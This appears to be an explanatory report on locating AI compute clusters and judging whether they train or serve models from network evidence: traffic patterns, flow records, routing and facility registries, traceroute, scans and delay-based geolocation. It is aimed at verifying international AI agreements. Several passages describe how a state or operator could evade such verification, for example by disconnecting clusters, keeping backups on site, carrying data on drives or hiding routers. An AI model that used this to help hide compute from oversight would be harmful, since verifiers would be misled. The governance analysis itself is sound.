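# Finding AI compute clusters and judging what they run from network evidence

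## What an AI cluster sends over networks, and who can see it

An AI cluster is a set of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. The heaviest such job is a training run, which uses a large body of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Meta's Llama 3 405B model took 54 days on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, for users or for the developer.

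In both kinds of work, accelerators in one building pass intermediate results to each other, while datasets, commands, user requests and answers travel between the building and the outside world. Anyone who can measure some of this traffic can make inferences about what the cluster is computing, often without reading any content, because the volume, timing and addresses depend on the computation. Much of the interest in this comes from proposals for rules on large AI systems, since enforcing a rule requires some way to check what a cluster is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists six possible layers of checking, one of which uses devices that intercept data between chips.

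### A training step

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model's layers in order. Each layer combines its input with its own parameters to produce values called activations, which it passes to the next layer. The last layer predicts each next token, and the accelerators compare these predictions with the real text to calculate an error. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and compute a correction for every parameter that would reduce the error. These corrections together are called the gradient. The accelerators apply the gradient to the parameters and start again with new text.

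The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, gives times of about 20 milliseconds per layer for the forward pass and 40 for the backward pass of a small model on one Nvidia L40S.

A job on a single accelerator sends none of this over a network, but large models do not fit on one. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model of 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes to store, and training needs 4 to 10 times the model's size in total memory, according to Avesani and colleagues. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The operator (the party that runs the cluster) therefore has to divide the job across accelerators, and how it does so determines the traffic.

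### Four ways to divide the job

In data parallelism every participant holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. The copies would drift apart if each applied only its own gradient, so at the end of the step they perform an all-reduce, an exchange after which every participant holds the sum of all the gradients. Cohen, Yallouz and colleagues (2025), in *Routing for Large ML Models*, describe the common ring version. With N participants in a ring, each cuts its data into N chunks and sends one chunk to its neighbour in each of 2N − 2 rounds. Each participant therefore sends

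2 × (N − 1)/N × the size of the gradient,

which comes close to twice the gradient's size once N is large. This happens once per step and in a burst.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model into groups of layers. Each accelerator runs its group and sends the activations to the accelerator holding the next one. During the backward pass, the corresponding gradients return along the same path, so only neighbours in the pipeline exchange data.

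Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across accelerators, which must then add up their partial results to complete the layer's output. This typically takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. Because the arithmetic has to wait for these exchanges, operators usually keep tensor parallelism within one machine, where the links are much faster. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a speed of 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, for Nvidia's third-generation switch between accelerators in a machine. A 400-gigabit link between machines carries 100 gigabytes a second, also counting both directions.

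Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many specialised sub-networks (experts) and a small gate selects a few of them for each token. The operator spreads the experts across the accelerators, and each token's activations travel to the selected experts and back. This produces an all-to-all exchange, in which the amount of data sent between any two accelerators can vary with the text.

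Avesani and colleagues consider a model of 128 million parameters, about the size of the 2019 model GPT-2, trained in steps of 524,288 tokens split into mini-batches of 32,768. Under data parallelism, eight accelerators share a single all-reduce of 256 megabytes per step. Under pipeline parallelism, each boundary between neighbours carries 50 megabytes forward and 50 back for every mini-batch, or 1.6 gigabytes over the 16 mini-batches of a step. Tensor parallelism requires four all-reduces of the same 50-megabyte tensor in each of 12 layers for every mini-batch, which adds up to 768 all-reduces and about 39 gigabytes per step. Duan and colleagues write that, except with long texts, the tensors in tensor parallelism are much smaller than the gradients in data parallelism. In this example that is true of a single exchange, but over a whole step the tensors add up to about 150 times the size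 of the gradients.

Large runs combine several of these methods, and their traffic is sparse and very regular. Duan and colleagues cite a traffic analysis of training for models with 175 billion parameters, in which 99% of accelerator pairs exchanged no data. Cohen and colleagues point out that the pairs that do exchange data do so repeatedly, at regular intervals and in similar amounts. Most techniques for inferring details of a run from its traffic depend on this regularity.

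Inference does not require exchanges across the whole cluster. A finished model's parameters no longer change, so there is no gradient to sum, and each copy of the model (a replica) can answer requests from its own parameters. An operator can run a hundred replicas in one hall or on five continents without the replicas having to exchange data. But a large model still has to be divided for inference, which creates traffic inside each replica. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note by nacicankaya, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread its serving units over 4 machines for reading prompts and 18 for generating answers. So heavy internal traffic does not prove that a cluster is training a model. A better sign is a synchronised exchange that links all the copies of the model and recurs with every step. Training and inference also differ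 in how much data they send out of the building.

### Internal traffic, external traffic and the networks that carry them

Internal, or east-west, traffic moves between machines inside a data centre. External, or north-south, traffic enters or leaves it. Internal traffic is far larger. nacicankaya estimates that 256 accelerators serving users send a combined total of less than 1 gigabit a second out of the data centre. A single internal link can carry 400 gigabits a second.

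Inside the building there are usually several networks, and each would give an observer something different:

- The compute network links the accelerators and carries gradients and activations. Its traffic is raw arithmetic, which shows how a job is organised and very little about its subject.
- On the storage network, the machines read training data and load or save the model's parameters. A saved state of a run, a checkpoint, is a large object: Duan and colleagues give 980 gigabytes for a model of 70 billion parameters.
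- The management network carries the commands that start jobs, the training scripts and, at a site that serves users, their prompts and the answers. The volume is low, but nacicankaya rates this traffic as the most informative about which task the cluster performs.

Some sites run storage and management over shared switches instead of keeping all three apart. Sources also use different names for the same cables. Duan and colleagues place storage on the "frontend" network with job management and inference, and reserve "backend" for the data exchanged during training. nacicankaya places storage on the "backend" because the data stays in the building.

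### Flow records and the trouble with RDMA

Network monitoring typically relies on flow records, log entries that show which two addresses exchanged data, how many bytes and when, but not the content. The records that Jiang and colleagues use contain a start time, a source and a destination address, the switches on the path, the size and the duration. Software for collecting flow records is cheap and many networks already run it, but its coverage of AI clusters is incomplete.

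In ordinary networking, a program gives its data to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which packages it and passes it to the network card. A monitor in the kernel can therefore count every transfer. Clusters mostly use RDMA instead, which transfers data directly between the memories of two machines. *RDMACell* (2026), a paper on balancing RDMA traffic, describes how the program places a request in a queue that the network card reads directly, without involving the operating system. *RDNet* (You, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors in the kernel cannot capture RDMA operations that run outside it. In its demonstration, a hostile program flooded a server with RDMA connection requests until the server failed after 1,017 connections, and neither machine's kernel showed any sign of the requests.

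Transfers are harder to see from the host machine in newer systems, because an accelerator can start one on its own and its instructions look to the host like any other memory operation. According to *SigmaTrace* (2026), tools that trace the communication libraries cannot follow a transfer past the start of the accelerator's own program.

The data still crosses a cable and a switch. RoCEv2, one of the two main kinds of RDMA, runs over Ethernet and wraps each packet in normal Internet headers, which switches read in order to forward it. So, at least for RoCEv2, Noction, a vendor of network software, overstates when it says that RDMA traffic is largely invisible to NetFlow and sFlow, the two common formats in which network equipment reports traffic. Jiang and colleagues built their system on such records. The switches copy the relevant part of each packet to a separate server, and the method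 has run on a production training platform since October 2024. ElastiFlow's *Optimize the way you train AI models with NetObserv* advertises a commercial collector for the same traffic.

InfiniBand, the other main kind, uses its own packet format and equipment. *InfiniBand Network Monitoring* (Hintze, 2021), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, reports that common traffic analysers cannot monitor it effectively, but that changing to RDMA over Ethernet with a suitable network card lets them do so. The cards also keep counters, and Juniper, a maker of network equipment, collects 30 of them for RDMA over both Ethernet and InfiniBand. These counters do not show which program or accelerator the traffic belongs to, a limit that *SigmaTrace* notes in the aggregate counters of vendors' profiling tools.

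An empty log from an ordinary collector is poor evidence that a cluster was idle. How poor depends on whether the collector ran on the hosts or the switches, and on which kind of RDMA the site uses.

### Five places to stand

A vantage point is the place in the network from which an observer measures. An autonomous system is a network under one administration that announces its own address blocks to the rest of the Internet. An exchange point is a site where many autonomous systems connect to pass traffic to each other. Round-trip time is the delay between sending a message and receiving the reply.

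| Vantage point | What is visible | What is hidden | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the Internet | Addresses that answer, the autonomous system that announces them, round-trip times | Traffic between other parties; everything internal | Nobody's for ordinary measurements of public addresses, within local law |
| Carrier or exchange point | Volume, timing and remote addresses of the external traffic on its own links | Encrypted content; traffic on other carriers' links or private fibre; everything internal | The carrier's or exchange's, unless a state compels access or collects in secret |
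| Cloud provider | Which machines each tenant rents, the wiring between them, flow records from the switches | The tenant's model, data and code; exchanges inside a machine | The provider's, within its contracts with tenants |
| Data-centre boundary | All external traffic, sometimes in readable form | Everything internal; signals concealed in timing or packet headers | The operator's, for any device on its premises |
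| Internal network | Which machines exchange data, how much and when; on the storage network, reads of data and saves of the model | Exchanges inside a machine or a copper-wired rack; most of what would reveal a purpose | The operator's, and for copper links also the equipment makers' cooperation |

Jiang and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei's cloud division, describe a cloud provider that knows little more than which machines a tenant has rented. Tenants don't disclose how many jobs they run, which machines each job uses or how the work is divided. Even complete switch records leave out tensor parallelism traffic, because it never leaves the machine.

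An observer at the boundary can sometimes read the traffic, according to nacicankaya's account of industry practice. Encryption between a user and an AI service typically ends at the company's relay servers near the user, so the traffic that reaches the data centre is often plain text. If the operator encrypts its own links between sites, an observer without the keys can see only the traffic's volume and timing.

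The methods differ in whether they need consent, as well as in what they reveal. Baker and colleagues distinguish devices that both sides have inspected and accepted from national intelligence work, which a state can carry out alone, without the operator's agreement. Intelligence work is also more adversarial, and third parties have a hard time checking its results.

### Five questions, from easier to harder

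For an observer who starts outside with no one's cooperation, the questions about a cluster run roughly in this order of difficulty.

1. Is there a cluster at all? Any trace in public addressing or in traffic volume may do, though a cluster with few outside connections leaves few traces.
2. Where is it? An Internet address contains no coordinates. Delay helps, because signals have a maximum speed and a short round trip therefore puts an upper limit on the distance.
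3. Is it training? *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed it as an open research question whether anyone can reliably sort workloads into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more confident about the present, and warns that the two signatures may converge as inference takes up more computation and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.
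4. How large is the run? This means the number of accelerators, the duration and the size of the model, and good answers need records from inside.
5. What is the model for? A gradient is a long list of numbers whether the model writes software or predicts protein structures. An answer has to come from content, such as prompts, datasets or scripts, or from outside the network altogether.

The order of the questions depends on the observer. A cloud provider knows the answers to the first two before it measures anything, and so does a verifier (a party that checks an operator's claims) at a site the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for everything a known data centre does, and the two tasks need different vantage points.

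### An example run

The calculations throughout use the same invented training run. An operator trains a dense model, one without experts, of 400 billion parameters on 8,192 accelerators. Each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. The run lasts 30 days and covers 3.5 trillion tokens, at 16 million tokens a step. That makes about 218,750 steps of just under 11.9 seconds each.

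These figures fit together. Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

The cluster performs 8,192 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 operations a second, or 8.5 × 10^24 in 30 days. The 40% utilisation is realistic, since Duan and colleagues report 38% to 41% for Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators. The example run uses a little over a quarter as many accelerator-days as Llama 3 405B's run.

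At two bytes per parameter, the full gradient is 800 gigabytes. With a ring all-reduce, each copy of the model sends about 1.6 terabytes at every step, counting all the accelerators that hold a part of it. Spreading the parameters across the copies as well, to save memory, raises this by about half, going by Duan and colleagues' figure for full sharding. At about two bytes a token, the whole training dataset is only 7 terabytes, less than the gradient traffic a single copy of the model sends in a minute. A checkpoint takes around 5.6 terabytes, scaled up from the 70-billion-parameter case, and doesn't have to leave the building.

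The hardware also determines how much of this an observer inside the building could record. On Nvidia machines, much of the gradient exchange crosses switches between racks. As nacicankaya points out, Google's TPU pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators. The whole example run would fit inside one pod, so a device on the links between pods would record no gradients.

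## Searching for an unknown cluster from outside

If nobody has declared the example cluster, an outsider with an ordinary Internet connection can search for it by consulting public records, sending packets to public addresses and studying the replies. Researchers have mapped the Internet this way for decades, and their maps show fairly well where networks meet. Training clusters are mostly located away from these meeting points, and their machines lack public addresses, so a search tends to find the edge of an operator's network or somebody's small server.

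### Address and routing records

Every public IP address belongs to a block that a registry has assigned to an organisation, and anyone can look up the holder. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks they can deliver to. Each announcement lists the networks, known as autonomous systems, that traffic to the block would cross. The public projects RouteViews and RIPE RIS collect announcements from networks willing to share them. An outsider can use this data to learn which network announces an address and which networks connect directly, because directly connected networks appear next to each other in the lists.

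An address's owner can nearly always be looked up. In *Inferring Cloud Interconnections*, Marder, claffy and Snoeren traced routes out of Microsoft's cloud and found a routing announcement or a registry assignment for all but 0.8% of the addresses they saw. Other databases identified the owners of about half the rest.

The record of which networks connect to each other has much larger gaps. In October 2020 Marder and colleagues rented virtual machines in every Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud region open to them, and traced the route from each machine to a random address in every announced block of 256 addresses. They compared the neighbouring networks they found with those in the public BGP collections from the same days.

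| Cloud | Neighbours found from inside | Neighbours in public BGP records |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4,110 | 327 |
| Microsoft | 3,889 | 300 |
| Google | 8,620 | 381 |

The public routing records contained less than a tenth of the clouds' neighbouring networks, and less than a twentieth of Google's. Clouds share few of their routes with the collectors that compile these records. The networks that do share routes pass on only their preferred path to each destination, so most private links to a cloud never appear. Seeing those links requires a vantage point inside the cloud, which anyone with a credit card can rent.

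Even a complete record would identify only the organisation. A large cloud provider announces addresses for many sites from the same few autonomous systems, and a cluster that rents space there shares those systems with every other tenant. A company that announces its own addresses is easier to follow, because a new block becomes visible as soon as the announcement spreads. The registry entry gives the holder's name and usually an office address, which may be far from the machines.

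### Facility registries

PeeringDB is a public database in which network operators list the buildings where they connect to other networks. Operators enter this information themselves because potential partners need to know where they can connect.

The entries are useful but incomplete. In *Mapping Peering Interconnections to a Facility*, Giotsas, Smaragdakis and colleagues compared PeeringDB in 2015 with the websites of 152 networks. The database lacked 1,424 links between networks and facilities for 61 of the networks, and it listed no facility at all for four. The operators had published the missing facilities on their own websites, so they were not hiding them. Giotsas and colleagues added the information from these websites and those of exchange points, which gave them a list of 1,694 facilities in 684 cities. Europe had 860, Asia 143 and Africa 31, which probably reflects publishing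 habits as well as geography.

PeeringDB entries also go out of date. When PeeringDB disagreed with IXPDB, a similar database, Marder and colleagues followed IXPDB on the advice of contacts at both databases. Exchange operators keep IXPDB up to date, while PeeringDB depends on each member to correct its own entry.

The bigger problem for a cluster search is that these registries cover interconnection facilities. These facilities lease secure space for routers and sell cables between customers, so they sit where many networks already are. A training site needs land and electricity, and it can be elsewhere because a private fibre can link it to an interconnection facility. An operator that wants no new partners has no reason to register. If the operator of the example cluster does appear in PeeringDB, its entry most likely gives the city where it picks up its Internet traffic.

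### Place names in hostnames

Routers and servers often have names as well as addresses. The holder of an address block can publish these names in the Domain Name System as PTR records, which map addresses to names. Many operators include a location in the name to help their own engineers. For example, one Netflix hostname contains "ord001", after ORD, the code for Chicago's O'Hare airport.

Such names are easy to read one at a time but hard to read by the billion, because each operator has its own naming habits. Chicago also appears as "chi", "chgo" and "northlake", and Tokyo has more than a dozen forms. *The Aleph* (Thiagarajan) describes a system that uses a language model to work out these habits one operator at a time. It first learns which part of an operator's names holds the location, then learns the operator's codes for places. It uses both to write text-matching rules that ordinary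 software can apply to the rest of the names.

Thiagarajan's group ran the system on PTR records from February 2024 covering 2,646 autonomous systems. The run took two days and cost about $500. It produced rules for 1,551 of the networks (58%) and identified 16,108 location codes for 6,025 cities. About two thirds of the codes were private abbreviations rather than standard ones such as airport codes. The rules placed 224 million of 1.16 billion records (19%) in a city. The group checked its results against information from operators and against measured delays. Thiagarajan reports high accuracy from both checks but gives no percentage.

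Coverage is better for routers at the borders between networks, though still partial. Giotsas and colleagues tried an older hostname tool, DRoP, on 13,889 addresses of these routers. It could locate only 32% of them, because 29% had no hostname and more than half of the remaining hostnames contained no location.

Hostnames also give a city at best, and operators don't have to keep them accurate. An operator may move an address to another router without updating the address's hostname, or publish a false one to mislead. Accelerators on a private internal network have no public hostnames, so an outsider can at most hope to read the name of the router in front of them, if the operator gave it one.

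### Traceroute and constrained facility search

Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the routers between two machines. Every packet carries a limit on the number of routers it may pass. Traceroute sends one packet with a limit of 1, another with a limit of 2, and so on. When a packet reaches its limit, the router there normally returns an error message from its own address, so the replies show the path.

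A path is only a list of addresses. To put them into buildings, Giotsas and colleagues combined traceroute with the facility lists in a method they called constrained facility search. The idea is that two networks can usually connect only where both are present. It works in a loop:

1. Find the point on a path where traffic passes from one network to another. If an address belonging to an exchange point lies between them, they meet at that exchange. Otherwise they have a private link.
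2. List the buildings that the network has in common with the exchange, or with the other network. If there is only one, the router must be there, provided that the lists are complete and the router is not connecting from a distance.
3. Test which addresses belong to the same router. Many routers number their outgoing packets from a single counter, so replies from two addresses that fit one rising sequence probably come from one machine. All its addresses must then be in the same building.
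4. If several candidates remain, trace routes towards other networks chosen to eliminate some of them, and repeat.

In the paper's worked example, network A has routers in buildings 1, 2 and 5. On one path, A hands traffic to an exchange present in buildings 2, 4 and 5, so the router it used must be in 2 or 5. On another path, A hands traffic directly to network C, which is present in 1, 2 and 3, so the router must be in 1 or 2. If the counter test shows that A used the same router both times, that router is in building 2.

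Giotsas and colleagues aimed traces from 8,517 vantage points in 170 countries at five large content companies and five carriers. After ten rounds, they had matched about 40% of the border addresses to a single building each. After a hundred, they had matched 70.65%, or 9,812 addresses. Hostnames located fewer than half as many of the same addresses, and only to a city. When checked against information from operators, exchange websites and other records, the building matches were at least 90% accurate for every type of connection. Missing data caused many of the failures. For a third of the unplaced addresses, the list had no facilities for the network concerned.

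The method depends on knowing which network runs each router, since misidentifying the owner leads to the wrong list of buildings. Marder and colleagues tested bdrmapIT, the leading tool for this, on routers whose Microsoft hostnames include the name of the neighbouring network. It was right 87.4% of the time. Removing some unsuitable assumptions about clouds raised this to 88.8%, and tracing one destination at a time raised it to 97.4%. The usual program traces many routes at once, so a routing change can corrupt all of them. The hostnames covered under a third of the private connections the researchers inferred for Microsoft's cloud, and none for Amazon's or Google's, so accuracy may be lower than 97.4% elsewhere.

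Both studies are old. Nothing in the method has expired, but anyone using it now would have to rebuild the facility lists.

This method is of limited use for finding a cluster, because the 70% refers to routers at the borders between networks and the method reveals nothing about what lies behind them. Even a border router can be far from where the lists suggest, because a network can rent a connection to a distant exchange through a reseller. About a fifth of the members of the Amsterdam exchange AMS-IX did so in 2013. An operator can also keep the routers behind its border from appearing in a traced route. Marder and colleagues traced a route from Google's Los Angeles region to the University of Pennsylvania in which every visible router belonged to the university, although Google has no direct link to it. Google's network had altered the packets' hop limits, so its own routers and those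 of the network in between never replied.

They could, however, locate connections between the clouds. Hostnames and exchange locations gave the city for every connection they observed between Amazon and Microsoft and between Microsoft and Google, and for 22 of the 64 between Amazon and Google. The clouds often connect to each other in the same cities. A trace to a cluster inside one of these clouds may end at a building full of routers in such a city, while the accelerators are somewhere farther along the cloud's own fibre. Delay measurements can put an upper limit on how far away the accelerators are, but only if some machine at the site replies.

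### Scans for exposed AI services

An outsider can also send a request to every address and see which ones answer like an AI system. IPv4, the older version of Internet addressing, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a fast scanner can try them all in a day.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for Ollama servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own machine. It listens for requests on port 11434 (a port is a numbered address for one service on a machine) and has no built-in password. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but some common ways of installing it open it to the whole Internet. The scanner looked for replies on that port, then requested the list of installed models and the Ollama version.

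Over 362 days of usable data, Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses running an exposed copy. Only 16,059 were active on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, 26.4% on a single day, and 10.3% on 90 days or more. The total from such a scan therefore depends heavily on how long the scan ran. It also counts addresses, and one machine may use several over a year.

Most of the models found were small. The most common was the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, a 271-megabyte download that runs on a laptop. The example run's model is about 3,000 times larger. The second most common had 1.5 billion parameters.

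Cloud and hosting companies were prominent among the networks. Alibaba Cloud accounted for 9.75% of observations, weighted by the number of days each address appeared, and the ten largest providers for 46.69%. China had 29% of the observations and the United States 22%. The country shares come from a commercial database that matches addresses to places. According to Marder and colleagues, such databases focus on end users' machines and are poor at locating network equipment. Hostnames were little help as a check because only 43% of the addresses had one, and only half of those names led back to the same address.

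A scan of this kind finds services that people carelessly left exposed, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions on accelerators is unlikely to run them behind an open Ollama port. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to other serving programs such as vLLM, which have different defaults and are installed differently. A training run is even harder to find because it doesn't need to answer requests from the public. At most, the scanner might reach a login server or a forgotten monitoring page. An exposed service on a cloud address also reveals nothing about the provider's other machines, which may include ten thousand accelerators in the next hall.

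### The Bitcoin mining map

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has used IP addresses to map one large computing industry, Bitcoin mining, by country, but it had help that an outsider might not get. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards. A pool's servers record the IP address from which each miner connects, and several pools gave Cambridge location data derived from those addresses.

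The map is known to misplace miners who connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server elsewhere. They show up in the country of that server. This matters most where mining is illegal, since miners there have the strongest reason to use a VPN. A search for hidden AI clusters would face the same problem, because addresses are least reliable for operators who are trying to hide.

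AI training clusters are harder to find than cryptocurrency miners because they have no common point of contact. Miners have to stay in contact with a pool to get paid, so a few companies can see a large part of the industry. A training cluster can work for weeks with little connection to anyone outside, and the amount it needs can be calculated.

### The external traffic of the example run

An outsider cannot measure how much data a site exchanges. A carrier can, on its own links. The example run's dataset takes 7 terabytes as token numbers, but the original text is about twice as large, at roughly 4 bytes a token:

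3.5 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 14 terabytes.

If the site fetches this text evenly over the 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the rate is

14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits / (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 43 megabits a second.

That is roughly the traffic of two or three films streaming in ultra-high definition.

Backups can add much more traffic. The earlier figure of 5.6 terabytes for a checkpoint equals 14 bytes per parameter. Allowing 16 bytes raises it to 6.4 terabytes, and sending one copy of that size to another site each day adds about 590 megabits a second on average.

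| Flow | Amount | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, fetched during the run | 14 TB in total | 43 Mbit/s |
| Off-site checkpoint, once a day | 6.4 TB a day | 590 Mbit/s |
| Finished model, sent out once | 0.8 TB | 2.5 Mbit/s, spread over the run |
| Same accelerators serving users | continuous | about 25 Gbit/s |
| Gradients sent by one copy of the model, internal | 1.6 TB a step | 1.1 Tbit/s |

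The serving figure of 25 gigabits a second is a rough assumption. It is somewhat below the ceiling of 32 gigabits a second for 8,192 accelerators implied by nacicankaya's estimate of less than 1 gigabit a second for 256. On that basis, the site would exchange about 40 times as much data when serving users as when training with daily off-site backups, and almost 600 times as much as when training without them. A carrier looking for the busiest data centres would therefore find the serving sites first, while the training site's traffic could look like that of an office building.

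The timing of the traffic, which averages hide, could help an observer. Sending the daily checkpoint over a 10-gigabit link would take about 85 minutes at full speed, and a carrier might notice the burst. But many companies also send large backups at a fixed hour. The operator can also keep its backups in the building, which removes over 90% of the run's external traffic. And it can fetch all the text before the run starts, in a little over three hours on the same link, so the import and the training don't coincide.

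These figures apply to text and to runs that take place entirely on one site. Images and video take far more space, so a site that imports petabytes of them would be more noticeable. If the operator divides the run between several sites, some of the data that copies of the model exchange has to leave the site.

The data does not have to travel over a network, since fourteen terabytes fit on a single large hard drive. In 2025 the press reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of drives holding training data, for use on servers rented there. A carrier's flow records for that data centre would not have shown the data arriving. The finished model, at 0.8 terabytes, can leave the same way. Border officials or an informant might still notice the drives.

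### Two views of signals intelligence

States can monitor more of the network than an outsider or a single carrier can, because signals intelligence (the interception of communications) gives their agencies access to many links at once, sometimes in secret. Proposals for checking AI agreements differ on how much this would help find a hidden cluster.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) doubt that an unknown cluster can be found by monitoring network traffic for patterns typical of large training runs. The distinctive patterns, such as the exchange of gradients, stay on the internal network, where an outside observer can't see them. The traffic that crosses the boundary consists of dataset downloads, software updates and checkpoint uploads, which they describe as modest and intermittent. This is a weak signal at best, and an operator that wants to hide can eliminate it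 by disconnecting the training network from the Internet or sending the traffic through ordinary channels. Their judgement is qualitative and they don't estimate the cluster size at which detection would fail, but the figures for the example run support their view.

Only two of the eight proposals they compare include cyber or signals intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list "cyber operations and communication surveillance" among the ways to find AI computing power. Their short entry notes that states already use signals intelligence and suggests three targets: AI developers, data centres and chip producers. Developers and chip producers are not clusters, but an agency that reads a chip maker's correspondence may learn of a large order and its delivery address without measuring any training traffic.

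Scher and Thiergart also don't expect a verification system to be able to rely on searching for secret data centres. They assume a state would be willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They think such a state could hide a site with 5,000 accelerators, and that several such sites could share one training run. They allow that detection may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, which is far more than the 8,192 in the example cluster. If smaller sites matter too, they would rather track chips from the factory, because so few factories make them.

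Baker and colleagues give intelligence a larger role, making it one of their six layers of checking. They group it with whistleblower programmes and staff interviews because all three depend on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Any of these people might mention the project over the phone or to the wrong person. In this account, intelligence agencies intercept messages between people, and the cluster's own traffic hardly matters.

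Baker and colleagues still say it is unclear how effective this layer is. A state could confine a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and the project may need fewer staff as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Their case for intelligence is therefore weakest against small, disciplined projects, which are also the most likely to disconnect their clusters from the Internet.

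The two sides disagree less than it appears from their lists, because they assume different kinds of surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten assume an agency that looks for a run in the packets entering and leaving a site, and against a careful operator they are probably right. Baker and colleagues assume an agency that monitors the communications of the organisation around the site, which continue even if the cluster is disconnected. Someone still has to buy the accelerators, arrange the power and hire the engineers, and most of that happens by phone and email.

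## Placing a known machine on the map by measuring delay

Once an observer has found a machine that responds, such as a login server or a border router, its response time limits how far away it can be. Researchers have used this limit to catch Internet services that give a false location. Governments and chip makers are now considering using it to check whether exported AI chips are still in the country where their owners say they are.

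### The speed-of-light bound

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A message has to reach the machine and the reply has to come back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, then

distance ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t kilometres.

A machine that answers within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres from the server that sent the message. Researchers use the term "landmark" for a measuring server whose location is known.

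On a map, each landmark's limit is a circle, and the machine must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. Suppose three landmarks are evenly spaced around a machine, each 300 kilometres from it. If the cables were perfectly straight and the machine answered instantly, each landmark would measure a delay of 3 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 300 kilometres. The three circles would meet at exactly one point, the machine's location.

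In practice the machine needs time to process the message, and cables rarely run straight. Both add to the delay, and the overlap grows quickly:

| Conditions | Round trip | Radius of each circle | Area of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight fibre, instant answer | 3.0 ms | 300 km | a single point |
| Half a millisecond of processing | 3.5 ms | 350 km | about 11,500 km², the size of Qatar |
| The same, with cables 1.5 times as long | 5.0 ms | 500 km | about 160,000 km², the size of Tunisia |

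A detour of that size is realistic. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a packet sent from Moscow to a server in New York. It went through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, and covered 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500.

A landmark close to the machine helps more than several distant ones. A fourth landmark 20 kilometres from the machine, with the same processing time and the same kind of detour, would give a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds. This places the machine within a circle of radius 80 kilometres and area about 20,000 square kilometres, which lies entirely inside the overlap of the first three circles. *On the Path to High Precise IP Geolocation* (2020) found something similar on RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. Accuracy did not improve with the number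 of landmarks, but the choice of landmarks affected the results.

Extra delay makes a circle larger, but the machine is still inside it. A short delay can therefore rule out many more places than a long one. A machine that answers after 80 milliseconds may be 8,000 kilometres away, or in the next street with a slow connection.

To show that a machine is outside a certain country, the verifier needs a circle that doesn't reach that country. Distances given by IAPS show how hard this can be. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 kilometres from Gdańsk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdańsk can rule out Kaliningrad only if the answer arrives in under 1 millisecond. With the processing time and detour from the table, a machine could pass this test only within about 33 kilometres of the landmark. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China, so the limit there is 6 milliseconds, and a machine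 could pass from over 360 kilometres away, a range that covers most of South Korea.

The figure of 200 kilometres per millisecond applies only to fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, so a verifier who suspects a radio link has to allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip. No signal can exceed that limit, but using it makes more machines fail even though their locations were reported truthfully. In the Gdańsk case, the distance within which a machine can pass shrinks from 33 kilometres to about 11. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS expects that machines close enough to pass would often fail, perhaps in more than half of cases.

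### Estimates from typical delays

A bound based only on the maximum signal speed is safe but produces large areas, so many methods try to shrink them by calibration. They measure delays between landmarks a known distance apart, estimate how far a signal usually travels in a given time on these networks, and apply that relation to the machine being located. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, and cites a 2023 algorithm with a median error below 10 kilometres where landmarks were plentiful and well placed.

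Calibrated distance estimates are less certain than the physical bound. If the machine's connection is faster than usual for the region, a calibrated circle can exclude its true position. Calibration can also overestimate distances, as the curve in *On the Path to High Precise IP Geolocation* did by about 30% for one set of landmarks. A verifier should use the physical bound to accuse an operator of lying, and the calibrated estimate only to decide where to look next.

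### Why an IP address is weak evidence

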